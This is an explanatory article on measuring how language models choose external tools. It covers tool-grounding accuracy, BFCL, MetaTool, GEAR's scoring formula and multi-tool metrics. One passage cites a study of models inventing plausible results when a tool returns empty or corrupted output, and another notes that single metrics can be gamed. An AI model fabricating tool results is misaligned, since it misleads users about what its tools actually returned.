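# Measuring Whether Language Models Select the Correct External Tool

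## Tools, tool calls and what "grounding" means

Tool-grounding accuracy is the share of test requests for which a language model picks the tool labeled as correct. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. A tool is an external function that the model can call, such as a calculator, a translator or a search engine. Tools let a model do things it cannot do with text alone. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using Claude models, gives sending an email and looking up today's weather as examples. When an app offers a model several tools, the model chooses which to use and can pick the wrong one.

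### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "What is 18% of 2,450?" into an app with three tools: a calculator, a translator and a search engine. The app sends the model the question and a catalogue of the available tools, each described by a machine-readable schema. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for the GPT models, a schema contains the tool's name, a note on when and how to use it, and its arguments, which are the values the model has to supply. The calculator might take one argument, an expression to evaluate, while the translator might take two, a text and a target language. The schemas are the model's only information about the tools, because the code that runs them stays in the app.

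The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names the calculator and gives "0.18 * 2450" as its argument. Anthropic stresses that the model only emits the request and other software carries it out. Here, the app reads the call, runs the calculator and gets back 441, which is the tool response. It sends the whole exchange back to the model with 441 added at the end, and the model answers that 18% of 2,450 is 441. On a longer task, the model might output another call instead of an answer, and the app would repeat the process until the model stopped making calls.

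This can fail at five points, starting with the decision to call. The model might do the sum unaided and write 414, or it might call a tool for a question that needs none. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) treats this decision as a separate stage, in which the model decides whether to use the available tool (a calculator, in some runs) before it writes an answer. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) lists two separate failures, one where the model relies on memory and one where it identifies the right tool but never calls it.

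The model then chooses a tool, and tool-grounding accuracy measures only this choice. A model that sends the percentage question to the translator fails at this step, regardless of what it does afterwards.

Then the model has to fill in the arguments. "18 * 2450" is a valid expression and gives 44,100. Sometimes the request doesn't include the right value. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed key details from requests, changing "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?". The weather tool is still the right one, but the model has no location to give it. They also describe a model that was asked to translate the user's name without being given the name, and translated the words "my name".

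A tool may fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server timing out or a company retiring an old service. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes failures that return an explicit error, such as a timeout message, from failures that are marked as successes but return empty, cut-off or corrupted content. This difference accounted for almost all of the observed variation in how models behaved.

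Finally, the model has to use the response. It can misread or ignore the calculator's result, 441. If the calculator returns nothing, a reliable model reports that the call failed instead of making up a plausible number.

An error at one stage of this chain can cause errors at later stages, which makes its source hard to identify. A model that chooses the wrong tool will usually supply the wrong arguments too, because different tools take different arguments. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore traces each visible error to the earliest stage that could have caused it, so a bad argument can count as a bad choice of tool. Models can still fail at other stages when the choice of tool is mostly correct, though. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) classified the failures of three models given hints that mostly pointed to the correct tool.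 As expected with such hints, only 6 failures were in the choice of tool. Another 44 were in the arguments and 81 were in the decision whether to call a tool, including 59 where the model should have made a call but did not.

### How to compute the score

The term comes from Lu, Yu and Khashabi (2023), in *GEAR*, who define it as "the percentage of correctly selected tools". To compute it, testers write a set of requests and label each with a target tool, the tool they consider correct. They run the model on every request, count the requests on which the chosen tool is the target tool, and divide by the number of requests. Here is an invented test with ten:

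| Request | Target tool | Model's choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 18% of 2,450? | calculator | calculator | yes |
| What is 37 × 46? | calculator | calculator | yes |
| Split a $96 bill five ways | calculator | calculator | yes |
| How many seconds are there in three weeks? | calculator | search engine | no |
| Say "good morning" in Korean | translator | translator | yes |
| Put this paragraph into French | translator | translator | yes |
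| What does "Feierabend" mean in English? | translator | search engine | no |
| Who won the 1998 World Cup? | search engine | search engine | yes |
| What is the population of Lyon? | search engine | search engine | yes |
| How tall is Everest in feet? | search engine | calculator | no |

A model that picks the correct tool for seven of the ten requests has a tool-grounding accuracy of 70%. A program that picked among the three tools at random would score about 33% on average, and one that always picked the calculator would score 40%, because four of the ten requests are sums. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tools were available and what mix of requests was used.

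The score also doesn't depend on anything that happens after the choice. If the model had sent the calculator "18 * 2450", the top row would still read "yes". The search engine might well have returned the right number of seconds in three weeks, but that row would still read "no".

Some published measures sound like a per-request score but count something else. *Tool Call Accuracy*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics, divides the number of correct calls by the number of calls in a reference list, and the order of the calls matters. The two scores differ when one request needs several tools. "What is 18% of the population of Lyon?" needs a search and then a calculation, so the reference list has two calls. A model that searched and then did the calculation without a tool would score one out of two. A per-request score gives no partial credit unless its designers add it, and if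 each request had a single label, they would have to decide which of the two tools counts as the target.

### Three uses of "grounding"

In AI, grounding something usually means tying it to something outside the model's own output. Writers on tool use apply the term to at least three different things, and a high score on one is only weak evidence of a high score on the others.

In tool-grounding accuracy, the model ties a request to a tool. This is the sense in *GEAR*.

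Other authors use "grounded" to describe the arguments. An argument is grounded if its value comes from what the user wrote or from another permitted source, such as an earlier tool response. *CAST* (2026) instructs a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, to assume that the choice of tool is correct. The judge then checks whether each argument value appears word for word in the permitted sources, and treats any value that does not as a hallucination. *CONFETTI* (2025) has a similar rule and gives airport codes as an example, so a model that filled in "BOS" for a user who had only written "Boston" would fail. *EVA-Bench* (2026) is more lenient and accepts format conversions, simple arithmetic on earlier results and reasonable inferences from the user's stated intent. The difference matters even for the percentage question, where the user wrote "18%" and the model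 passed "0.18". A literal reading of the word-for-word rule would reject that value, while the lenient rule would probably accept it.

The third use concerns the final answer, which is grounded if its claims rest on what the tools returned. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a judge model to check each claim in an answer for support in the tool responses. An answer can be grounded in this sense even when the model chose the wrong tool. Suppose the model sends the percentage question to the search engine, finds a page that works out 18% of 2,540, and reports 457.2. The answer is grounded because the number comes from a tool response, but the number and the choice of tool are both wrong. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) scores the calls against a reference and, separately, the answer against the tool responses.

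The meaning of "groundedness" can change within a single page. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, which documents a set of automatic graders, lists "groundedness" as one of six criteria for tool-call arguments and also describes a "Groundedness" grader for the final response. Its grader for the choice of tool is called "Tool Selection".

The most confusing use of the term is DataRobot's *Tool Grounding*, a test with nearly the same name as the score. It is part of the software company's evaluation package and measures whether tool data reached the final answer. The tester plants a unique value in the tool's data source, where the model can find it only by querying the tool, and then asks a question whose answer is that value. The case scores 1 if the response contains every planted value and 0 otherwise.

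The test costs little to run and needs no judge model, and a pass is strong evidence because a model is very unlikely to guess a long random string. But the program checks only the final response, so the score doesn't show which tools the model called. A model scores 1 even if it called two wrong tools before the right one, and 0 if it called the right tool immediately but left the value out of its answer. A model that refused to answer also scores 0. The program looks for an exact text match, ignoring only capitalization, so a planted "48213" would not match "48,213" in the response. The test suits tools that look up information, but not calculators, because a model can work out that 18% of 2,450 is 441 without a tool, which leaves no secret value to plant.

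### Mock responses

Many tests never run the real tools. A mock response is a tool response that the testers wrote, recorded or generated for the test. In the example, the test program would return "441" to the model in the format a real calculator would use, without running a calculator.

Using live tools takes time and money and can do damage. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, cite limits on how often a program may call live services, the risk of unintended changes to real customer data, and the frequent lack of a separate test environment. *ClawsBench* (2026), which replaces Gmail, Slack and three other office services with imitations, adds that tests on live services are hard to repeat.

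A test that scores only the model's first choice of tool can end before the tool responds. Mock responses matter when the model then has to use what the tool returns.

### What should a test score?

Researchers and companies disagree about whether to score the choice of tool, the decision to call one, or the result.

Scoring the choice is the simplest. A program compares the name of the tool the model chose with the name in the label, the comparison gives the same result every time, and an error can be traced to one step. But the score depends on the label, and for some requests the best choice may be no tool. Anthropic advises developers that translation and general-knowledge questions do not need a tool, because the model can answer them from its training. By that advice, a model that says "good morning" in Korean without a tool has chosen sensibly, but the ten-request test above would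 mark it wrong. A test that also scored abstention, the decision to call no tool, could give it credit.

Outcome scoring grades the final answer, or the final state of whatever the model was working on, regardless of the steps the model took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a post for developers of coding agents, leans toward this approach for complex tasks. It recommends looser checks on whether the steps solved the problem, rather than requiring a fixed sequence of tools, because a model may take "an unexpected but entirely correct path".

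Testing whether a model recognises that it lacks a tool can give a quite different picture from testing its final answers. Treviño and colleagues took 575 requests, removed the tools they needed, and asked each model whether it had the right tools for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the gap in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%. Yet their final answers passed at almost the same rate, 25% for Claude and 28% for GPT-4o, partly because a model can do the work of many of the missing tools itself. A company that wants a model to stop when it lacks the right tools would therefore miss a large difference between the two if it counted only finished tasks.

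Outcome scoring is also difficult, because somebody has to judge the outcome. Laskar and colleagues ran 17 models through 500 customer-support scenarios and graded each conversation in two ways. A rule-based program checked mainly that the model had called every required tool and that the conversation had ended, and five judge models assessed the conversation as a whole. One small model, Ministral-8B, passed the program's check 86.8% of the time but passed the judges' assessment only 10.8% of the time on average. This gap is a strong reason not to rely on tool checks alone, although the judges also graded adherence to company procedure, so not every failure was a wrong outcome. The judges also disagreed with each other. One judge passed 33.8% of the conversations by GPT-5.4, the best model in the study, while another passed 58.6% of the same conversations.

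## The case for scoring the chosen tool against a label

Two judge models gave the same GPT-5.4 conversations pass rates almost 25 points apart. A program that checks tool names against labels always gives the same calls the same score. The model being tested may still behave differently on a second run, but consistent grading makes small differences easier to study. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compared ways of formatting schemas, used only the parts of a larger test with fully deterministic grading.

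The comparison also takes few resources. It needs a schema for each tool and a label for each request, but no judge model or working tools. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the standard test of this kind. Its program checks the structure of each call instead of running the tool, so the test can cover thousands of functions without a working copy of each one.

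Scoring tool choice on its own also distinguishes that ability from the others a task requires. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 390,000 examples of tool use, then scored its tool names and arguments separately. With 20 tools available, the model named the right tools on 93.0% of single-turn requests. But on average, only 31.6% of its calls had both the right name and exactly the right arguments, or 52.4% when similar wording counted as a match. The 31.6% score alone would have suggested that the model was bad at using tools in general. The separate scores show that most of its errors were in the arguments, which more practice at choosing tools would do little to fix.

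The same approach can show where a choice goes wrong. When a catalogue holds thousands of tools, a model has to search it before choosing one. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both steps on a catalogue of 16,464 web services. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, found 72% of the target tools in its searches but included only 11% of them in its final selection. A better search engine would hardly have helped, because the model passed over most of the target tools it had already found.

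Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, used this kind of diagnosis to find a practical fix. They sorted small models' wrong choices by type and found that the most common error was a plausible tool name that did not exist in the catalogue. They then showed each model a description of each tool, asked it many times for a name, and renamed the tool to whatever the model suggested most consistently. This reduced errors of this type by 80% without retraining.

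### How BFCL checks a call

A basic BFCL item has a request, one or more function schemas and a reference answer. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test in a UK government library, includes an item in which the user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model gets the schema of one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes the number of trials (`n`), the number of successes (`k`) and the probability of success (`p`). The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. BFCL's designers meant to grade this group of items by running the function, but the reference call works equally well for checking the structure of the model's call.

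The checker first parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and a named branch holding each argument's value. A character-by-character comparison would reject a correct call that had an extra space or listed its arguments in a different order. Comparing trees avoids this, because parsing discards the extra space and the checker looks up each argument by name.

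The checker then compares the tree with the reference. The function name has to match. Every required argument has to be present, and the model may not invent new ones. Each value has to be of the right type, such as a number or a piece of text, and has to be among the values listed in the reference. The reference can list several values if more than one is acceptable, for example both "New York" and "New York City".

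Suppose Model A outputs `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, k=5, n=20)` and Model B outputs `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60)`:

| Part of the call | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | calc_binomial_probability | matches | matches |
| `n` | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| `k` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `p` | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Verdict | | pass | fail |

Model B's call fails because it wrote 60% as 60, and one wrong value fails the whole call. The checker does not compute the probability (about 0.13%), so a bug in the function would not change either verdict.

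Model B chose the right tool, so tool-grounding accuracy would count its call as correct. BFCL's pass rate is therefore stricter than tool-grounding accuracy. The model had only one function available in this item, a type BFCL labels "simple". BFCL's "multiple" items offer several functions of which one fits, "parallel" items need several calls to the same function, and "parallel multiple" items combine the two. When an item needs several calls, they can come in any order, but one wrong or missing call fails the item.

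### Four versions of BFCL

BFCL has expanded beyond this check. *STAR* (2026) traces the "non-live" part of the test to V1, a fixed set of single-turn requests compiled by the Berkeley team. Because these items are public, developers may have trained their models on them, knowingly or not. V2 added "live" items, which use requests and function descriptions contributed by users. V3 added multi-turn tasks, in which the model has to work through a conversation with several user messages. V4 (2025) added web search and memory tasks, and tests of whether a model can handle different call formats.

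The newer parts need other grading methods. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that, after every turn of a multi-turn task, a program checks the model's response and the state of a simulated environment, such as a virtual file system. Both must match the reference on every turn. *UniACE* (2026) instead uses a judge model to grade these tasks and instructs it to accept arguments that are equivalent in meaning. This avoids penalizing harmless differences in wording but no longer guarantees a repeatable verdict.

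EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a program that runs the test, lists 5,106 items in 22 groups. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports results by group for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025. The main ones are:

| Group | What the model faces | Items | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Python | one function | 400 | 95.8% |
| Simple, JavaScript | one function | 50 | 74.0% |
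| Simple, Java | one function | 100 | 62.0% |
| Multiple | several functions, one fits | 200 | 96.0% |
| Live multiple | the same, from users | 1,053 | 80.7% |
| Irrelevance | no function fits | 240 | 80.0% |
| Live irrelevance | the same, from users | 884 | 73.4% |
| Multi-turn, base | a conversation | 200 | 63.5% |
| Multi-turn, missing function | a needed function is absent | 200 | 50.0% |
| Multi-turn, missing parameter | a needed detail is absent | 200 | 38.5% |
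| Multi-turn, long context | a conversation with much more text | 200 | 33.5% |

The three "simple" rows show how much of a BFCL score can be unrelated to tool choice. In each row, the model has only one function available, yet its score drops by a third between Python and Java. Differences in how the languages write values and types are a more likely cause than confusion about tools.

The "multiple" rows come closest to measuring tool-grounding accuracy. In those rows, the model scores 96.0% on the Berkeley team's items and 80.7% on items from users. The gap could be due to leaked test items or to harder requests, since users write less tidily than researchers. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

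Scores by group are still useful for diagnosis. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* also covers Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model specialized in writing computer-checked proofs. The model had almost stopped calling tools and scored 9.0% on "multiple" but 95.8% on "irrelevance", where the checker only verifies that the model made no call. After further training on 100 examples of tool use, "multiple" rose to 92.5% and "irrelevance" fell to 21.7%, while the base multi-turn score reached only 17.5%. An average over the groups would have shown an improvement and hidden that the model now called tools when none fitted.

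BFCL's headline number is a weighted average in which choosing a tool for a single request plays a small part. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page on a site that collects test scores, gives V4's weights as 40% for agentic tasks (web search and memory), 30% for multi-turn tasks, and 10% each for live items, non-live items and irrelevance. The live and non-live items, which are scored by matching a call against a reference syntax tree, therefore make up only a fifth of the overall score.

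An IBM Granite model shows the effect. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that the untuned model scores 87.0% on non-live items, 76.5% on live items and 76.0% on irrelevance, but 23.0% on multi-turn tasks and 37.8% overall. The three single-turn parts contribute about 24 points to the overall score and the multi-turn part about 7, which leaves about 7 for the agentic tasks and implies a score of roughly 17% on them. The model passes most of the tests in which it has to pick a tool, but a reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that it usually picks the wrong one.

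Small models now do well enough on the oldest part of the benchmark that it no longer separates them clearly. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports 88.5% on non-live items for a 4-billion-parameter model, slightly above the Granite model. Patil and colleagues likewise found that the leading models of 2025 handled single calls well but had trouble with memory and long conversations.

Overall scores from different sources may also differ simply because the testers ran different groups of tests. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the team's own evaluation software, states that the program counts any group the tester did not run as zero when it calculates the summary scores. A team that skips the web search tests to save money will get a lower overall score for the same model.

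### MetaTool

MetaTool, which Huang and colleagues released in 2023, focuses more narrowly on tool choice. Lee and colleagues describe its selection test as 4,287 cases with 199 tools, divided into four tasks. In the similar-tools task, the model has to tell apart tools with overlapping functions, such as a Sudoku tool and a tic-tac-toe tool. The scenario task asks for tools that suit a certain kind of user, such as a student or a software engineer. In the reliability task, no suitable tool is available, and the model should report this instead of naming one. The multi-tool task has requests that need more than one tool. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) uses a further set of 1,040 MetaTool queries, which test whether a model recognizes that it needs a tool.

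Lee and colleagues ran the four selection tasks on several models and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gives some idea of the level in the test's early years, next to three commercial models from 2025:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tools | 61.5% | 79.6% | 70.0% | 75.6% |
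| User scenarios | 73.9% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| No suitable tool | 53.5% | 76.3% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Several tools | 78.7% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 85.1% |

No model was best at every task. GPT-4.1-mini was the best of the four models at telling similar tools apart but the worst at requests that needed several tools, where even the much smaller Llama model beat it. Qwen2.5-3B, which is smaller still, recognized a missing tool in 83.6% of cases, almost as often as Claude, but got only 48.7% of the similar-tools cases right. Someone building an app with many overlapping tools would learn more from the row for similar tools than from an average of the four rows.

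Models in 2026 still made many errors on MetaTool. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 72.6% for GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, and 83.1% for DeepSeek-V3. When GPT-5 nano had three attempts at each request, it was correct at least once on 78.5% of requests. It was wrong all three times on the remaining 21.5%, so those errors are not random slips.

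Wang and colleagues then gave the model guidance on each tool, which another model had written from records of earlier calls. The guidance covered the tool's main function, patterns of successful use and common problems. With it, GPT-5 nano scored 81.7% on its first attempt, better than the best of three attempts without it. Many of the repeated errors probably came from schemas that contained too little information. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with this particular catalogue, because the guidance is specific to each tool.

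### Requests that need several tools

When a request needs more than one tool, the label is a set of tools, and the score no longer has to be a simple yes or no. For example, the label for "What is 18% of the population of Lyon?" is {search, calculator}. A model might call the search engine, send a French page it found to the translator, and then call the calculator. It would have made both necessary calls and one that is not in the label.

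Let *t* be the number of target tools, *c* the number of tools the model called, and *h* the number of target tools it called. Here *t* = 2, *c* = 3 and *h* = 2. The table also includes scores for a model that calls only the search engine, so *c* and *h* are both 1.

| Measure | Formula | Search, translator, calculator | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | h / c | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
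| Recall | h / t | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2h / (c + t) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Exact set match | 1 if h = c = t, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict precision | 1 if c = t and every called tool is a target, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexible precision | h / (the larger of c and t) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Each expected tool appears at least once | share of the t tools that appear | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

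Dai and colleagues use the first four. Precision falls when a model calls tools it doesn't need, and recall falls when it leaves out tools it does need. A model can get perfect precision with one safe call, or perfect recall by calling every tool, so either score is easy to game on its own. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Exact set match gives credit only when the model calls exactly the target set of tools.

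Strict and flexible precision come from Liang and colleagues. The flexible version gives partial credit and differs from ordinary precision when a model makes too few calls, because the program fills in the missing calls with empty ones that count as wrong. This is why the search-only model gets 0.50 instead of 1.00. The strict version is all or nothing and usually agrees with exact set match. Read literally, though, its formula would give a score of 1 to a model that called the search engine twice and never used the calculator, because it made two calls and both names are in the target set. A program can prevent this by removing each target once a call has matched it.

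The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. On Dai and colleagues' catalogue of 16,464 services, GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models, 0.569 against 0.552 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude did better on exact match, which requires the whole set to be right, scoring 0.388 against 0.336. GPT-5.5 got slightly more credit on average for sets that were partly right. The F1 difference is too small to read much into with 765 test requests, but the exact-match difference amounts to about 40 requests.

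All-or-nothing scoring can also be too strict to be informative. Liang and colleagues applied it to whole conversations, giving a conversation zero if any tool name in it was wrong, and both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0%. With partial credit, Claude scored 34.8% and GPT-5.2 Instant 16.1%. A developer choosing between the two would need the partial-credit scores, although neither partial-credit score is evidence that a model could get through such a conversation without a mistake.

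The last row of the table has the opposite weakness. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures "tool selection accuracy" by checking whether each expected tool appears at least once among the model's calls. This is the formula for recall, so the model with the unnecessary translation gets a perfect score. It would also get one if it had called every tool in the catalogue.

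The metric deducts nothing for extra calls, which are common enough to matter. In Liu and colleagues' chemistry tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.74 rounds of calls on tasks that needed two. They use the metric only to supplement a score for the final answer. They also removed or rewrote tasks that a model could solve with fewer calls than the reference, so the metric shows reasonably well whether a model skipped a necessary step. It would be a poor choice for an assistant with access to email or payments, where an unnecessary call can do more damage than a missing one. For those tools, a tester should at least report precision alongside it.

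## How GEAR defined and measured tool-grounding accuracy

In 2023, Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built GEAR to choose tools with less computation, and used tool-grounding accuracy to compare it with other methods. They published the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2024. They used GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-3, which have 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three models are now far out of date, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

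At the time, developers had two main ways to get a model to use tools. They could train it on a fixed set of tools, as the developers of the Toolformer model did, but it then needed more training before it could use a new one. Or they could put worked examples in the prompt, which took no training but required examples for each type of task and often several calls to a large, expensive model. GEAR uses small models to choose the tool and a large model only once, to write the final tool call.

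Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023) had taken the second route in *ART*, which became GEAR's main rival. They wrote worked examples for 15 tasks and grouped the tasks into five clusters, such as arithmetic and search. For a new task, ART puts examples from similar tasks into the prompt, and a large model writes a solution in steps, picking tools as it writes. Whenever a step names a tool, ART pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the response.

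### One target tool per dataset

Lu and colleagues needed a target tool for every request but did not label requests one by one. They took existing datasets, most of them built to test language models on something other than tools, and gave each whole dataset a single target:

| Type of request | Datasets | Target tool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | ASDiv, GSM8K, SVAMP | calculator |
| Translation | IWSLT, in six languages | translator |
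| Open questions | NQ-Open, WebQS, TriviaQA | Wikipedia search |
| Commonsense questions | CommonsenseQA, COPA, SocialIQA | question-answering tool |

GSM8K, for example, consists of school word problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The target tool for every GSM8K problem is the calculator. The IWSLT requests combine a passage in another language with an English instruction such as "How do you say ... in English", and their target is always the translator.

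This way of labeling takes very little work. Counting each IWSLT language separately, there are 15 sets of about 1,000 requests, so 15 decisions labeled roughly 15,000 requests. But the labels' accuracy depends on the assumption that every request in a dataset needs the same tool. That is reasonable for the problem about Janet's ducks, since a calculator can work out (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. It is weaker for the two kinds of questions, because the search and question-answering tools overlap in what they can do.

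Each dataset has only one correct tool, so a program that always picked the calculator would score 100% on GSM8K and 0% on IWSLT. A score on one dataset is therefore little evidence of how well a system selects tools. Choosing randomly among the four tools would score about 25% on every dataset.

### How GEAR chooses a tool

GEAR never asks a model which tool to use. It tries all of them and compares the results:

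1. GPT-Neo answers the request without any tools. This answer is the draft.
2. For each tool, GPT-Neo reads a few examples of how to call it and writes a call for the request. The program runs the call and records the tool response, which is empty if the tool cannot parse the call.
3. The program gives each tool a score, based on the tool's description and on how much its response looks like the draft.
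4. The tool with the highest score wins. A large model, GPT-J or GPT-3, then writes a new call to that tool, and the tool's response to this second call becomes the final answer.

With four tools, GEAR needs five calls to a small model for the draft and the trial calls, and one call to a large model. This slightly understates GEAR's use of large models, because the question-answering tool was itself ChatGPT, so the trial run in step 2 could send a request to a large model before GEAR had chosen a tool. Trying every tool would also be a bad idea if one of them had effects outside the program. In a larger test, the program used mock responses for two such tools during selection.

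The score for each tool is a weighted average of two parts:

f = γS + (1 − γ)P

S is the similarity between the request and the tool's description. A small model called MPNet turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and S is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. S is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The calculator's description mentions questions that contain numbers and require arithmetic, so S should be higher for an arithmetic problem and the calculator than for the same problem and the translator.

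P measures how similar the draft and the tool response are in form. If the draft is a number, a tool that returns a number gets a higher P than one that returns a paragraph, whether or not either number is right.

The weight γ (gamma) is 0.75, so f = 0.75S + 0.25P. Lu and colleagues found that P was on average about three times as large as S, so they chose the weights to balance the two.

### Working out the similarity in form

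To compute P, the program sorts the words in the draft and in the tool response into four patterns: English text, non-ASCII characters (such as Chinese characters or accented letters), numbers and symbols. "Hello World 2023" becomes two English patterns and one number. A word can contribute more than one pattern, so the German "lächeln" counts as English, non-ASCII and English again.

For each pattern *j*, let *dⱼ* be the number of times it occurs in the draft and *rⱼ* the number of times it occurs in the tool response. Let *D* and *R* be the total number of patterns in each, and *K* the number of kinds of pattern, here four. Then

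P = the sum over all patterns *j* of [(*dⱼ* + λ) / (*D* + λ*K*)] × [*rⱼ* / *R*] × log(1/*pⱼ*)

The first bracket is the pattern's share of the draft, and the second is its share of the response. Their product is large only if the pattern is common in both. The constant λ (lambda), set to 1, adds one to every count in the draft, so a pattern missing by chance from a short draft still has a nonzero share.

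The last factor gives more weight to rare patterns. Each *pⱼ* is a prior estimate of how common the pattern is in ordinary text: 0.78 for English, 0.18 for non-ASCII characters, 0.05 for numbers and 0.02 for symbols. Two texts that both consist of a number are therefore a closer match than two texts that both contain English words. The printed priors sum to 1.03, although probabilities should sum to 1.

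In an illustration by Lu and colleagues, the draft is "4" and the calculator returns "450". Suppose that the search tool returns nine English words and one number. The draft contains one pattern, so the denominator of the first bracket is 1 + 4 = 5 for both tools. With natural logarithms (the formula is printed with "log" and no base), P works out as follows:

| | Calculator: one number | Search: nine English words, one number |
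|---|---|---|
| English term | 0 | 1/5 × 9/10 × ln(1/0.78) = 0.045 |
| Number term | 2/5 × 1/1 × ln(1/0.05) = 1.198 | 2/5 × 1/10 × ln(1/0.05) = 0.120 |
| P | 1.20 | 0.16 |

The calculator's P is about seven times as high as the search tool's. Multiplied by 0.25, P adds 0.30 to the calculator's total and 0.04 to the search tool's. The search tool could score higher overall only if its description were much closer to the request, giving it an S at least about 0.34 higher than the calculator's. Scaling the priors to sum to 1 would barely change the totals, since P would become 1.21 for the calculator and 0.17 for the search tool.

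GEAR does not need the draft "4" or the response "450" to be correct, and at least one of them must be wrong. For the problem about Janet's ducks, GPT-Neo's draft was "janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and a smaller model, GPT-2 medium, wrote "i make $2". Neither draft gives the correct answer, $18, but both contain a number, which is some evidence that the request calls for a tool that returns numbers. A small model can therefore be good enough to choose a tool even when it is far too weak to solve the problem.

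The formula favors rare patterns so strongly that, when a draft consists only of English words and has at most 11 of them, a bare number gets a higher P than a response entirely in English. A short verbal draft therefore tilts the score toward the calculator whenever GPT-Neo writes a call that the calculator can parse. If the calculator can't parse the call, the response is empty and P is 0, so the problem doesn't arise. The description score can also outweigh the tilt.

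Lu and colleagues also list symmetry among the formula's properties, so swapping the draft and the response should leave P unchanged. This is true only if λ is 0. With λ = 1, swapping "4" and the search response in the example raises P from 0.16 to 0.43. This doesn't affect GEAR's choice of tool, because GEAR always puts the draft in the same place, but anyone reusing the formula should keep the order fixed.

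### Results with four tools

Lu and colleagues compared GEAR with versions of ART they had rebuilt for their own tools. In the prompting version, a language model (GPT-Neo or GPT-3) judges which examples are most similar to the request. The other version, description matching, uses MPNet to compare texts by meaning and picks the closest match, without a draft or trial calls.

| | GEAR with GPT-Neo | GPT-Neo prompting | GPT-3 prompting | Description matching |
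|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 85.0% | 28.2% | 47.3% | 99.4% |
| Translation | 83.1% | 30.0% | 65.1% | 97.0% |
| Open questions | 61.0% | 12.6% | 53.0% | 47.1% |
| Commonsense questions | 64.7% | 11.2% | 33.9% | 37.8% |
| Computing cost (billions of operations) | 1,573 | 5,455 | at least 728,420 | 160 |

Each percentage is an average over the datasets of that type. For open questions, only the average is safe to quote, because two tables in the paper list the same three GEAR scores for different datasets.

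The first two columns are the fairest test of GEAR's procedure because both use the same small model, GPT-Neo, so the difference in accuracy comes from the procedure. Prompting GPT-Neo did little better than random choice on arithmetic and translation, and worse than random on the questions. When GPT-Neo only had to write a draft and some trial calls, it scored between 61% and 85%.

GEAR scored higher than GPT-3 on all four types with a tiny fraction of the computation, but the prompting method behind the GPT-3 column was not ART's best. Paranjape and colleagues describe two ways to find similar tasks. One tries each of the five clusters on about 50 labeled examples of the new task and keeps the cluster that works best. The other asks the large model whether two tasks are similar. The second method did worse on five of six tasks in their comparison, and GEAR adapted it for the prompting columns.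 The 47.3% on arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-3 would have picked a calculator from a plain list of tools.

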